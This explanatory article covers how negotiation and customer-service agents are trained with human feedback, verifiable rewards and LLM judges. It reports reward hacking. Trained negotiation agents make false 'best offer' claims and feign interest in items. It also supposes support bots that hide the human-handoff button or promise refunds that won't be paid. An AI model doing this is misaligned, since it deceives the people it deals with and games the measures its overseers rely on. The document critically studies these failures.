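# Training Negotiation and Customer-Service Agents with Human Feedback

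## How human feedback trains a conversational agent

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, on people's judgements of what it writes. Developers use it, usually together with other methods, for agents that negotiate prices or handle customer complaints. In both jobs, people can usually tell which of two conversations went better, but they find it very hard to write down the rule they used to decide.

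*Teaching LLM to be Persuasive* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the training data of an agent at Fliggy, Alibaba's travel platform. On a phone call, the agent asks a hotel manager to cut the price of a room to 140 yuan. The manager refuses and asks how anyone could run a hotel at that price. Annotators chose between two replies. The shorter one simply asks whether 152 yuan would be all right. They chose the longer one, which acknowledges the manager's concern, adds that nearby hotels are cutting their prices and that a slightly cheaper room is better than a lost booking, and then proposes 152 yuan.

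Suppose a customer writes to a shop that her kettle arrived cracked, that she already reported this last week, and that she wants her money back. The shop could simply confirm the refund and offer further help. Or it could first apologise for not answering her earlier message, then promise £32 on her card within five days and tell her she doesn't need to return the kettle. Most people would prefer the second reply.

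A formula that agrees with these choices is hard to write. Scoring replies by money doesn't work, since both answers to the manager contain the same 152 yuan and the customer gets £32 either way. Counting sympathetic phrases works for these two pairs but fails on another from Fliggy, in which a manager asks whether 83 yuan would leave any profit and the preferred reply is that of course it would, followed by a request not to joke and a proposal of 90. Choosing the longer reply works in all three cases but fails in a further Fliggy pair, where the longer reply contains an internal term that the agent must not use with hotels. One could keep patching the formula for a long time. RLHF instead trains a second model on many such choices to predict the next one.

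### Policy, reward and episode

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with learning by trial and error. The *policy* is the model in training, treated as a rule for choosing the next message or action. Given the conversation so far, it assigns a probability to everything the agent might write next. The *reward* is the number that training is designed to increase, and it can be given for a single reply or a whole conversation. An *episode* is one complete attempt at the task.

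Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduces the terms "policy" and "reward" with the example of a thermostat. The policy is a rule for switching the heater on and off, and the reward is one point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. This reward can be written in one line of code, but nobody has an equally short way to write a reward for tact.

In the usual form of RLHF, each episode consists of one prompt from a fixed collection, one reply from the policy, and one score for the whole reply. This suits a question with a single answer better than a negotiation, where what the hotel manager says next depends on what the agent has just said, and a reply that looks good by itself may lead nowhere. The episode can instead be the entire call, with the reward at the end. Somebody then has to play the manager thousands of times, and developers commonly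 use a *user simulator*, a language model that plays the customer or the other party in training or testing.

### From comparisons to a score

The training data consists of *preference pairs*, each made up of two candidate replies to the same conversation and a person's judgment of which is better. Raters don't have to give each reply a numerical score.

Later work builds on the method OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. As Lambert describes it, the developers first trained a language model to imitate roughly 10,000 good answers, most written by people. They then collected comparisons of replies to 33,000 prompts and used them to train a *reward model*, a model that predicts which reply people would prefer. Finally, they used 31,000 prompts to train the language model to write replies that the reward model scored highly.

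A reward model is usually itself a language model, with a small extra layer that turns its reading of a conversation and a reply into one number. The numbers get their meaning from the *Bradley-Terry formula*, a standard way of modelling paired comparisons. If replies A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), then

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two replies score 1.2 and 0.2, the difference is 1, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about a 73% chance that the rater prefers the first reply. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Because the formula uses only the difference, scores of 11.2 and 10.2 also give 73%, so a score of 1.2 on its own does not mean that a reply is acceptable.

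Training adjusts the reward model so that the formula gives high probabilities to the choices raters made. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. In the example, the penalty is about 0.31 if the rater preferred the first reply and 1.31 if the rater preferred the second, so the model receives a much larger penalty for a confident mistake than for a confident correct prediction.

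The formula places all replies to a prompt on a single scale. If half the raters prefer brisk replies and the other half prefer warm ones, the best fit scores the two alike, which reflects neither group's preference. In its basic form, the formula also ignores how strongly a rater prefers one reply. Meta added a term for strength of preference when it trained Llama 2, but removed it for Llama 3 after finding that it helped less at larger scale. Collecting more comparisons per prompt doesn't always add information. The InstructGPT team had people rank between four and nine replies to a prompt, which produces 6 to 36 pairs, but the pairs overlap so heavily that mixing them freely into the data made the reward model overfit. The team therefore treated all the pairs from one prompt as a group.

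### Training against the score

Once the reward model is trained, the policy writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones slightly more probable. These steps then repeat. This is risky because the reward model only approximates the raters' judgments, and the raters cannot check everything. A rater who reads the hotel exchange cannot tell whether nearby hotels really are cutting their prices. If raters like the claim, the policy can learn to make it on every call, whether or not it is true. Raising the measured reward without doing what the designers wanted it to measure is called *reward hacking*.

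The classic safeguard is a *drift penalty*. Training maximises

average reward − β × (drift from the starting model)

where the drift is a quantity from information theory, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each reply that the policy now writes, one divides its present probability by its probability under the starting model and takes the logarithm; the divergence is the average of these logarithms. The developer sets β, the price of drifting.

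The choice of β can greatly change the result of training. Suppose the starting model writes each of two replies half the time, and their scores are again 1.2 and 0.2. The best possible policy under this objective multiplies each reply's original probability by e^(score/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. The better reply's share rises from 50% to 73% with β at 1, and to above 99.99% with β at 0.1. If the starting model wrote the better reply only 1% of the time, training with β at 1 would raise that share to just 2.7%. The penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model, including its bad habits, which is one reason to begin from a model that already writes decent replies.

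Lambert notes that many developers have stopped using the penalty when training on mathematics and similar tasks, where a program can check the answer. The Fliggy agent is also trained without it, although much of its reward comes from human preferences. Its developers train only a small set of added weights and rely on that restriction to keep the updates stable.

Three algorithms are common in this field. *Proximal policy optimization* (PPO) trains a second network alongside the policy to predict how much reward to expect. The update makes the words in a reply more probable if the actual reward exceeds the prediction, and less probable if it falls short. PPO also limits the size of each update. With a 20% limit, the policy gains nothing further by making a word more than 1.2 times as probable as it was when the policy wrote the reply.

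*Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, drops the predicting network. The policy makes several attempts at the same task, and training subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score, then divides the result by the group's spread. If four attempts at one negotiation earn 8, 6, 4 and 2, the average is 5 and the attempts count as +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. If all four earn the same score, the policy learns nothing from them. Dividing by the spread magnifies small differences between nearly equal scores, and some researchers leave that step out.

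*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) needs neither a separate reward model nor fresh replies. It trains directly on the preference pairs, raising the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the starting model. It has the same mathematical goal as the objective above and makes the same Bradley-Terry assumption, but takes much less computation. However, its best results tend to be worse than those of methods that score fresh replies. One reason Lambert suspects is that the pairs usually contain replies by earlier or other models, so the policy gets no correction for the mistakes it is making now.

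### Where the reward comes from

PPO and GRPO can use any number as a reward, and a reward model is only one source. A *verifiable reward* comes from a checkable fact, with no human or model judging. A program can compare the answer to a sum with the correct one, or it could compare the refund the agent sent with the amount the customer paid. An *LLM judge* is a large language model that scores replies or conversations according to written criteria. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes the common version with a rubric, in which the developer splits quality into separate criteria, the judge assesses each one, and a program combines the results into one reward.

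*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes a trade-off between reward models, which apply almost anywhere but need preference data and can be opaque, and verifiable rewards, which are reliable but need outcomes that a program can check. Language-model judges are attractive because they are cheap and a developer can change their criteria in an afternoon without collecting new data. Lambert estimates that a single human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while a model's judgment costs less than a cent. He also reports that judges are inconsistent and tend to favour their own writing over other models'. His rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but has little bias, whereas model judgments have little noise but are biased. Bias is arguably worse for training, since noise tends to average out over many comparisons and a policy can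 learn to exploit a consistent bias.

Most current systems therefore combine several sources of reward. DeepSeek's R1, a widely copied model from early 2025, used verifiable rewards for reasoning problems and reward models for general conversation in its final stage of training. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* lists several research systems that pair rule checks with judges or reward models, and the Fliggy agent uses all three.

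The term "human feedback" is loose enough to include training in which people's ratings reach the policy only through an automated judge. People may rate a few hundred conversations, after which a developer rewrites the judge's criteria until its scores agree with theirs. The judge then scores everything the policy produces in training. Since no person has read the conversations that changed the policy, developers need to measure how closely the judge's scores match those people would give.

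### What a deal is worth

In a negotiation, a party's *reservation price* is the worst price at which it would still accept a deal. The *surplus* is the gap between the buyer's and the seller's reservation prices, and a deal divides this surplus between them.

Besides a target price, the Fliggy agent's instructions give it an "acceptable price", and it may neither propose nor accept anything higher. This limit is close to a buyer's reservation price. In the instructions' example, the target is 100 yuan and the limit is 120. Suppose the hotel manager would accept no less than 105. The surplus is then 15 yuan. A deal at 110 gives 10 yuan of it to the platform's side and 5 to the hotel, while a deal at 118 gives them 2 and 13. If the manager's minimum were 125, no price would suit both, and the agent should end the call politely. Under a reward for closing deals, that would count as a failure.

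The argument that negotiation needs no human feedback starts from the fact that anyone who knows both reservation prices can compute each side's share exactly. In the cracked kettle case, the only such number is the £32.

Developers build both kinds of agent in roughly the same order. They decide which parts of a good conversation a written rule can score, choose whose judgement to collect on the rest, and combine the two into a reward. They train the policy on that reward, over single replies or whole conversations, and then look for what it has learned to exploit. They test the agent with simulated and human partners before release, and continue to measure its performance with real customers afterwards. They use the errors they find in deployment to guide the next round of work. The Fliggy team, for example, built one of its test sets from 45 conversations chosen to cover the errors of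 an earlier deployed model.

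## Deciding what a written rule can score and what it cannot

Because a program can compute how a deal divides the surplus, price negotiation looks like the easiest place to do without human feedback. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer this way and collected no human preferences at all. The reward for a deal is

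R = (B − P) / |B − C|

where B is the buyer's budget, C is the seller's cost and P is the agreed price. The budget and the cost are the two reservation prices, so as long as the budget is the higher of the two, the formula gives the buyer's share of the surplus. With a budget of $50, a cost of $30 and a price of $35, the buyer keeps $15 of a possible $20 and earns 0.75. A price of $30 would earn 1, and a price of $50 would earn nothing.

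A negotiation that ends without a deal scores 0, the same as a deal at the buyer's full budget. If the buyer proposes a price above its budget or breaks the required message format, the episode stops and the buyer gets −1. For some products the budget is lower than the seller's cost, and the training program doesn't let the seller go below its cost, so any deal would exceed the budget. The formula gives such a deal −1 or less, and training raises anything lower to −1, so the buyer does best by leaving with 0.

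If the buyer got its price of $35 by inventing a quote from a rival shop, it still scores 0.75. If the invented quote brings the price down to $33, the buyer scores 0.85, and training makes that kind of message more likely.

### What the buyer learned

The buyer and the seller both started as the same open model, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, and training changed only the buyer. They bargained over real products from Amazon, 802 for training and another 128 for testing. The buyer was given its budget and the seller its cost. Every turn had three parts: private reasoning that the other side never saw, a line of dialogue, and a formal move such as an offer of $35, an acceptance or an exit. A program read the price from the formal move, so nobody had to interpret the dialogue.

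In each iteration, the buyer made eight attempts at each of 64 products, with at most six rounds of talk per attempt. GRPO compared the eight attempts at each product, and training used no drift penalty. Sixty iterations produced about 30,000 negotiations, far more than a team of raters could read closely.

Liu and colleagues divide the training into four phases. The untrained buyer opened with offers close to its whole budget. Over the first 12 iterations its opening offers fell steeply, because lower prices earned more reward. Between iterations 12 and 20 they were so low that many negotiations ended without a deal, and the average reward stopped rising. The buyer then raised its opening offers a little, and the deal rate recovered. From iteration 30 to 60 it lowered them again but still closed about 90% of the negotiations in which a deal was possible.

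Liu and colleagues credit the last phase to persuasion. They say the buyer had learned to keep the seller talking, and they point out that conversations grew longer. But their appendix shows that, where a deal was possible, conversations were longest around iteration 20 and then settled at a shorter length. They also didn't run the trained buyer with its dialogue removed, which would have shown how much of the gain came from the offers alone.

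On the test products, the trained buyer earned 0.77 on average, against 0.01 for the untrained model and 0.40 for GPT-5.4 with high reasoning, the best of the other models. The trained buyer and GPT-5.4 both closed about 92% of their negotiations, so the difference came from the prices. In closed deals, the trained buyer took 84% of the surplus and GPT-5.4 took 44%. Training also cut the share of negotiations in which the buyer exceeded its budget from about 10% to 0.1%.

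The trained buyer's skill carried over, with some loss, to a seller it had not faced in training. Against GPT-5.4 as the seller, the trained buyer earned 0.41 and closed 75% of its negotiations, while GPT-5.4 as the buyer earned 0.18 and closed 91%.

*Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much of the same team, trained a seller instead of a buyer. The seller talks to three buyers in separate private conversations and can send only seven messages in total. Its reward is its profit divided by the gap between the list price and the cost, with a maximum of 1. The buyers were copies of the buyer from the earlier study, which already bargained hard. The trained seller received a reward of 0.58, compared with 0.12 for the best untrained competitor, GPT-5.1 with high reasoning.

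Most of that lead came from better prices, partly because the trained seller made 99.5% of its sales to the buyer with the largest budget. It did this without seeing any budgets, even though the buyers all opened with similar low offers. GPT-5.1 contacted more buyers on average but sold to that buyer only 38% of the time. In the sample dialogue, the trained seller quotes the list price to each buyer in turn and then returns to the one who raised his offer, a strategy nobody had given it examples of.

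### The case for leaving people out

Liu and colleagues argue that negotiation is unusually well suited to verifiable rewards because the final price and whether the agent stayed within budget are both on record. The multi-buyer paper adds that human raters would make the agent worse. According to Liu and colleagues, raters tend to reward agreeable language over sound strategy, and models that learn from them give money away to keep a conversation pleasant.

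A rater who reads the negotiation above doesn't see that the seller's cost was $30, so he can't tell whether $35 was a good or a poor result. He might also mark down an opening offer of $10 for a $70 bottle of cologne as rude, and then the buyer would never learn that such an offer can work. A reward based only on the result lets the agent discover methods that the rater would not have thought of or would have disliked on sight.

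No company knows the other side's cost in a real negotiation, but ranking several attempts at the same product doesn't require it. The budget and the cost stay the same across those attempts, so the money saved puts the deals in the same order as the formula does. A harder problem is that the seller in training is a user simulator, so the reward measures success against that simulator, not against real sellers.

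*Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (Tabacof and Joglekar, 2026) shows how this can go wrong. Tabacof and Joglekar, of Fin AI Research at the customer-service software company Intercom, trained sellers from four sizes of Google's open Gemma 4 model, from 2.3 to 31 billion parameters. The sellers practiced against two GPT models acting as buyers. Each seller then faced Claude Sonnet 5 and a newer GPT model, GPT-5.6-Terra, in 1,152 test negotiations. Scores ran from −0.3 for no deal to 1 for the best possible contract.

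At the same learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model, the smallest seller gained nothing measurable from training and the largest gained 0.078. Tripling the rate helped the small models in particular. At the tripled rate, the 12-billion-parameter seller scored 0.60, compared with 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.50 for GPT-5.6-Terra in the same role. It had already scored 0.53 before training, so training accounts for only part of its lead.

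When the researchers raised the rate to ten times the original for the smallest seller, its overall score rose by 0.05. The whole gain came against the GPT buyer, which belongs to the same family as the practice buyers. The seller's score rose by 0.112 against that buyer and showed no detectable change against Claude. Its writing also deteriorated. More than 90% of its messages contained a stray bracket from the machine-readable part of the turn, and some contained unfilled blanks, such as "specializing in [mention your specialty]". The reward included a deduction for malformed turns, but it applied only when a program failed to read the formal move, which happened in under 3% of turns.

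Tabacof and Joglekar conclude that "A programmatic reward is still a proxy". This seems right, and it weakens the claim that a computed outcome removes the need for judgement. The arithmetic is correct, but somebody still has to choose the opponents and notice the brackets.

### False claims in the sample dialogues

The two studies by Liu and colleagues include dialogues from before and after training. In the single-buyer study, a buyer with a budget of $56 negotiates for a cologne that has a list price of $70 and costs the seller $23.24. The untrained buyer offers $50, then offers $56 and truthfully tells the seller that this is its maximum. The seller accepts, and the buyer receives a reward of 0.

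The trained buyer opens at $10 and says that it is really tight on budget. It moves to $25. When the seller asks for $35, it offers $30 and says, "I can go no higher." It could go to $56, and in its private reasoning for that turn it notes that $35 is within the budget. The seller agrees to $30 and the buyer earns 0.79.

Some of these lines may not come from training. The buyer's instructions contain a sample reply that pleads a tight budget, which the trained buyer more or less copies. In the paper's example of a valid turn, a buyer with a $50 budget says it can only do $35. Training adds a reason to keep such lines and drop the honest one, since the buyer loses money by stating its true limit and is not penalized for misstating it. Liu and colleagues counted prices and broken budgets but not false statements, so we can't tell from their results whether such statements became more common.

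The multi-buyer dialogue supports the same conclusion. A stroller organiser has a list price of $34.99 and cost the seller $18.75. The trained seller tells buyers in four consecutive messages that it can't accept less than the list price, and in one of those messages it calls $34.99 its minimum. It then accepts $32.50 and earns 0.85. The untrained seller also bluffs, saying first that it needs at least $22 and then that its minimum is $20, but it sells for $19 and earns 0.015. Both sellers misstate their limits in this pair of dialogues, but only the trained one maintains its claim long enough to profit from it.

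Many people would forgive all of this as ordinary haggling, since experienced buyers and sellers expect false "best offers" from each other. An invented rival quote is more serious because the listener may take it as a fact about the market and act on it. None of these sample dialogues contains an invented quote, but the reward has no term that distinguishes one from a false best offer, so training would favour invented quotes if they worked better.

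For *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues collected 5,808 dialogues in which two people divided a small set of books, hats and balls. Each person had their own point values for the items and could not see the other's. The researchers trained a model to imitate these dialogues and then to earn as many points as it could. Without being programmed to do so, some of the resulting agents feigned interest in an item that was worthless to them so that they could later give it up as though it were a concession.

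The same study had a stranger problem. When the researchers let both sides of the conversation learn, the agents' messages drifted away from human language. Points depended on the final division, not on whether anyone else could follow the discussion, because readable English had seemed too obvious to put in the reward. The researchers dealt with this by keeping one side fixed and continuing to train partly on the human dialogues.

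### The next deal, and terms without a price

A formula that scores a single deal also doesn't measure how that deal affects later ones. In the Amazon experiments, the seller starts every episode with no memory of earlier ones, but companies often deal with the same people again. Liu and colleagues mention that Walmart uses automated negotiation with thousands of its smaller suppliers. A supplier who feels cheated this year may quote a higher price next year or stop answering.

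The reward in the single-buyer study would be the same whether a seller's troubles were real or invented. In one test, the researchers told the seller to act desperate and beg for a better price at every turn. The trained buyer still earned 0.70, compared with 0.38 for GPT-5.4, and Liu and colleagues describe the other models' concessions as "artificial empathy". Ignoring the pleas is reasonable if the seller is a chatbot with invented troubles, but it may be a mistake if the seller is a small firm that really is close to bankruptcy and makes a part the buyer can't get elsewhere.

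Tabacof and Joglekar provide better evidence because they measured what happened to the other side. They trained the 31-billion-parameter seller at two learning rates, and the two versions scored almost the same, 0.620 and 0.623. With the first version, the buyers' losses equaled 93% of the seller's gain, so training had mostly taught the seller to take value from the buyers. With the second, the buyers lost about half as much, and the two sides' combined benefit rose. A company would probably prefer the second version for customers it wants to keep, but it couldn't identify that version from the seller's score alone.

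A developer can try to repair the formula by adding a fraction of the other side's benefit to the agent's reward. At 0 the agent is purely selfish, and at 1 it values a dollar for the other side as much as a dollar for its own. The company can't look up the right number between them in its database, so someone has to choose it.

Whoever writes the rule must also choose a score for a failed negotiation. Liu and colleagues set it at 0. Tabacof and Joglekar set it at −0.3, which is lower than the score for the worst contract their seller could sign, so the seller always does better by signing than by walking away. This would suit a shop with stock to clear, but not a supplier with other customers waiting.

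The choice of what a written rule scores can improve an agent without any ratings of individual messages. In *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023) used the task of dividing books, hats and balls, and found that agents trained in the usual way against a simulated partner failed to learn the value of compromise, so partners often walked away without a deal. They then trained several variants with different bargaining styles and tested them with human partners. The best was a selfish agent that maximised its own points while also avoiding walkaways, by finding divisions that were good for both sides.

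This supports using computed rewards, because it suggests that some apparent consideration for others can come from scoring a lost deal properly. But the experiment measured points from single negotiations in which nobody had to meet again, so it is weak evidence about customers who remember how they were treated.

An agent can also reach the same price whether or not it follows procedure. A purchasing agent might have to get a manager's approval above a certain amount, read out the cancellation terms before the other side agrees, or hand the call to a person when the other side asks for one. Separate rules can catch many skipped steps, much as the −1 penalty catches an offer above the budget. It is harder to write a rule for whether the other side had a fair chance to think.

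The biggest difficulty appears when a contract has more than one term. Tabacof and Joglekar's sellers negotiate between seven and ten terms at once, and the score of a contract comes from a weighted sum,

U(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + …

Here φ₁(x) measures how good contract x is on the first term, and w₁ is how much that term matters to this party. The program then rescales the sum so that the party's worst possible contract scores 0 and its best scores 1. These scores are verifiable in the simulation because a program generated the weights.

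Suppose a software company can get £10,000 a year for a one-year contract, or £9,000 a year if the customer commits to two years. The price term rises steadily from 0 at £8,000 to 1 at £10,000, and the length term is 0 for one year and 1 for two. If price has a weight of 0.8 and length has 0.2, the one-year contract scores 0.8 and the two-year contract scores 0.6. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the scores are 0.6 and 0.7, and the company should prefer the longer contract. The one-year contract scores higher only when the weight on price is above two thirds.

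Most companies have never written down such a weight. Their sales manager could probably say which of the two contracts she would sign, and after enough of these choices one could estimate the weights. But her choices are preference pairs that compare whole contracts instead of replies, so the reward would still depend on human feedback, which it was supposed to avoid.

### What support metrics count

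Customer support also has many metrics, but none measures the outcome as directly as a price does. *Automation rate* is the share of support conversations that close without a human operator, whether or not anyone solved the problem. *Resolution* means the customer no longer has the problem. *Handling time* is the average time from opening a case to closing it. The *satisfaction score* is the average rating from customers who answer a survey afterwards.

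The automation rate is the easiest metric to inflate. A bot can raise it by hiding the button for reaching a person, or by repeatedly asking for the order number until the customer gives up. The case then closes without an operator and counts as a success.

Scoring agents on handling time rewards haste. A bot that sends a link to the help page and closes the case in one minute scores better than one that spends ten minutes finding a lost parcel. The average may even improve if the customer has to come back twice, since three short cases have a lower average than one long one.

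Satisfaction scores come only from customers who answer the survey, so a bot can raise its scores by inviting only cheerful customers to take it. It can also promise a refund that the company won't pay, because the customer fills in the survey before finding out. A bot that refunds everybody will also score well, because the scores don't include what the refunds cost the company.

Resolution is what the company wants, but it is hard to measure because many customers never write back to confirm that a problem is gone. A company may therefore count a case as resolved if the customer says nothing for a few days, which would include customers who have given up. Making cases difficult to reopen would raise this measure without solving any problems.

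A bot with a higher automation rate can solve fewer cases. For example, bots A and B each receive 100 similar cases. Bot A closes 80 by itself, an automation rate of 80%, but 20 of those customers come back with the problem unsolved. Bot B closes 70, a rate of 70%, and 5 come back. If the customers who didn't return got what they needed, bot A solved 60 cases and bot B solved 65. Bot A also makes more work for the staff, who have to handle the 20 cases it passed on and the 20 that returned. That is 40 cases, compared with 35 for bot B.

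If training gave one point per closed case, it would favour bot A's behaviour. The company might subtract a penalty p for each customer who returns, which gives bot A 80 − 20p points and bot B 70 − 5p. Bot B then scores higher only if p is more than two thirds. With a penalty of half a point, which might seem sensible, bot A still scores higher, by 70 to 67.5.

Even a penalty of 1 relies on the assumption that silent customers had their problems solved. If 10 of bot B's silent customers had given up, and none of bot A's had, bot B would have solved only 55 cases and bot A would be the better bot. Returns also take days or weeks to arrive, so the score at the end of the conversation can't include them. A company that trains on same-day data in effect sets p to 0.

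### Checking the database

Support conversations often leave records that are firmer evidence than a survey. For example, an order record shows whether a refund reached the card. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built a test called tau-bench around this idea at Sierra, which sells customer-service agents.

The test has two settings, an online shop and an airline. A language model plays the customer, with instructions about who the customer is and what he wants. The agent has a written company policy and tools to look up and change orders or bookings. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one that the correct actions would have produced. If the customer also needed information, such as the total of a refund, the program checks that the agent's replies contain it. The agent gets 1 if it passes every check and 0 otherwise.

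For the cracked kettle, the expected database would show a £32 refund to the customer's card and no return request. The agent could ask its questions in any order and still pass. It would fail if it refunded £30 or issued the £32 as store credit. This check is a big improvement on the automation rate, because an agent that talks the customer into giving up leaves the database unchanged and scores 0.

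The rule still has gaps. An agent can leave the database correct even if it refunds the £32 without first asking whether the customer would prefer a new kettle, or blames her for the crack. The order record also won't show that an agent promised the money by tomorrow when it will take five days. The rule can also be too strict. An agent that adds a £5 voucher as an apology fails if the voucher isn't in the expected database, even if a manager would gladly have given it. People who read the conversations therefore sometimes disagree with the scores.

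The method also depends on knowing the correct result in advance. Tau-bench uses customer instructions and policies written so that each task has one correct result. When a real customer brings an unusual complaint, nobody has written the expected database beforehand. A company can still check parts of the result in live conversations, for example that no refund exceeds what the customer paid.

### Sorting the parts of a good conversation

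For both tasks, the developer therefore lists what a good conversation should contain and asks what information would show whether a particular conversation has each item. If the logs, the database and the company's written limits are enough to decide this when the conversation ends, a program can score the item. Other items require someone to read the conversation and judge it. Some depend on later events, so nobody can score them when the conversation ends.

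| | Negotiation | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable now | Agreed price; offers within the budget; approval for large amounts | Refund matches the payment; identity check before account details |
| Needs judgement | Whether the pressure was fair; how to trade terms that have no price | Whether the explanation was clear; whether to make an exception |
| Known only later | Whether the supplier delivers and will deal again | Whether the customer returns with the same problem |

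A broad item such as "be honest" usually needs splitting before a developer can decide which parts a written rule can score. Once a program has picked out a claim such as "I can go no higher", it can check the claim by comparing the offer with the agent's budget, which the developer knows. A claim that nearby hotels are cutting their prices can be checked only if the company has current prices for those hotels. Deciding whether a true statement gives a misleading impression takes judgement. A promise made sincerely on Monday to deliver by Friday may still turn out to be false.

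It also helps to write beside each rule the easiest way to satisfy it without serving its purpose. For example, an agent could satisfy "no false maximum" by complaining about its budget without naming a figure, and "no return within seven days" by telling the customer to wait eight. If the agent could easily find such a workaround, the rule needs a second check, which will often be a question for a person to answer.

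Some outcomes, such as whether a customer comes back, can't be scored right after a conversation, so they need a substitute in the meantime. A company could ask experienced operators to read a conversation and predict whether the customer will return, then compare their predictions with what happens over the next month. If the predictions are accurate, the company can use the operators' judgement in the reward while it waits for the actual outcomes. It is better to check this before training, because if the predictions are no better than chance, the agent would only learn to please the operators.

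Another difficulty with the items that need judgement is that the answer may depend on who is asked. The customer with the cracked kettle would probably say a £5 voucher was the least the shop could do, but the shop's accountant might disagree.

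## Choosing whose judgement to collect

The customer and the accountant disagree about the voucher partly because they want different things, but they also have different information. The customer knows whether the £32 has arrived but has probably never read the shop's refund policy. An operator can look up the policy and the order, but may never learn that the customer gave up. Someone hired to compare replies usually has only the text.

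| Source of judgement | What it draws on | Main cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators and experts | The text, plus their knowledge of the job | Paid time for every comparison | Preferring claims they can't check |
| Operators at work | The live case and the customer's records | Minutes taken from each case | Tiredness; approving of their own habits |
| Past operator replies | Records the operator had open at the time | Checking, since the replies already exist | Facts the agent can't look up |
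| Customers' ratings | The customer's own experience | Very little | Too few raters, and unusual ones |
| Customers' behaviour | What customers write and do | Very little | One action with several possible meanings |

### Experts and annotators

Fliggy used several kinds of expert for its hotel agent. Zhuang and colleagues collected 6,632 preference samples over repeated rounds of annotation. Language experts annotated almost half of them (3,178), and human negotiators annotated 1,211. Negotiators also developed 1,991 samples from demonstrations, which are sample replies for a model to imitate. The demonstrations covered every path through the company's call procedure. Business experts collected the remaining 252 samples from live calls.

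In one pair, a hotel manager has refused to change today's price but agrees to 116 yuan for a king room tomorrow. In the first reply, the agent says it won't bother him any more and says goodbye. In the second, the agent confirms that it will set tomorrow's king room to 116 yuan and change nothing else, then says goodbye. The annotators chose the second. A reader judging only by tone might well pick the first, which is polite but ends the call without confirming the deal.

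Annotators who know the job can still make mistakes. They preferred the reply saying that nearby hotels are cutting their prices, which the agent had no way of knowing. Under its instructions, the agent knows only the target and current prices and must not invent information. The same instructions suggest telling managers that a price is high for the district, so the annotators may have thought such claims were allowed.

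Fliggy trained on the samples together, so its results don't show whether a negotiator's judgement was more useful than a linguist's. A company with a small budget would want to know, since there are usually fewer negotiators and their time costs more. It could have both groups judge the same few hundred pairs and look at where they disagree.

### Operators at work

Airbnb collects judgements from the people who already answer its customers. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with 40 operators and more than 5,000 support cases. The operators had hours to reply to customers' messages, which left them time to annotate.

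For each case, the system searched Airbnb's policies, help articles and past cases, and offered the operator two draft replies. The operator marked which draft was better and by how much, then recorded whether she would use it and why. She also marked which of the documents used for the draft were relevant, and added anything she needed that the search had missed, such as an unwritten practice or the status of a booking.

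An outside annotator would find that last step, noting missing knowledge, very hard, and operators find it harder once the case is closed. In a comparison on about 2,000 cases, reviewers agreed with 76.5% of the notes operators wrote during the case and 63.9% of those they wrote afterwards. Timing made little difference to the other three steps, so operators can leave those until the customer has an answer.

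The median time for each step was between one and two minutes. The averages were much higher and added up to nearly 16 minutes per case. At the pilot's rate of about 11 cases a day, that would take an operator almost three hours. This is hard to reconcile with the report that annotating operators stayed about as productive as their colleagues. Perhaps some of them left the form open while they did other work.

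An operator can strongly prefer one of two drafts without being willing to send either, and this difference affected the results. When the team trained on clear preferences alone, a helpfulness score rose from 0.694 to 0.766, but a score for how well the model's citations matched the operators' fell from 0.123 to 0.109. When the team also required that the operator had adopted the draft, helpfulness rose less, to 0.718, and the citation score rose to 0.137.

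A language model compared the annotations with what operators had sent and removed doubtful examples before training, dropping 14.3% of the data for the search models and 34.5% for the model that writes replies.

After retraining, the system found 70.8% of the relevant documents among its top 75 results, up from 63.4%. Helpfulness, as scored by models that predict operators' preferences, rose from 0.658 to 0.713. People preferred the new system's replies in 60% of comparisons and the old system's in 33%, and operators adopted drafts 4.5% more often.

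The live feedback accounts for only part of these gains. Airbnb also retrained the models on older annotations, which staff had made in spreadsheets away from live cases. That alone raised the search result to 67.0% and helpfulness to 0.691, about half of the search gain and 60% of the helpfulness gain. The test cases also came from the pilot's own data, which favours models trained on the rest of it.

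Without the filter, the pilot data gave exactly the same search and citation scores as the older annotations, so any advantage in those scores depended on filtering. Zhao and colleagues don't report randomly assigning cases or operators to the old and new systems, so the rise in adoption may have other causes, such as operators growing used to relying on drafts. The clearest benefit is speed. An update took three months with the older method and weeks with the new one.

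### Why a correct reply can be a bad example

Most companies already have years of operators' replies, and training a model to imitate them requires no new annotation. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) examined such replies at T-Tech, which was building an agent to answer questions about referral bonuses. A program based on GPT-5.2 split 2,760 replies into 8,680 factual claims, then checked each claim against the documents and customer records that the agent could use.

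The program verified 74.8% of the claims. But one reply usually contains several claims, and only 54.8% of the replies had no unresolved claim or question.

Manual review suggested that operators were wrong in at most about 5% of the unresolved claims inspected. About half of the unresolved claims, some 1,130, concerned a particular customer's records, such as which deadline applied. About 580 relied on general rules missing from the documents, and about 480 concerned procedure, such as whether the company would reconsider a decision.

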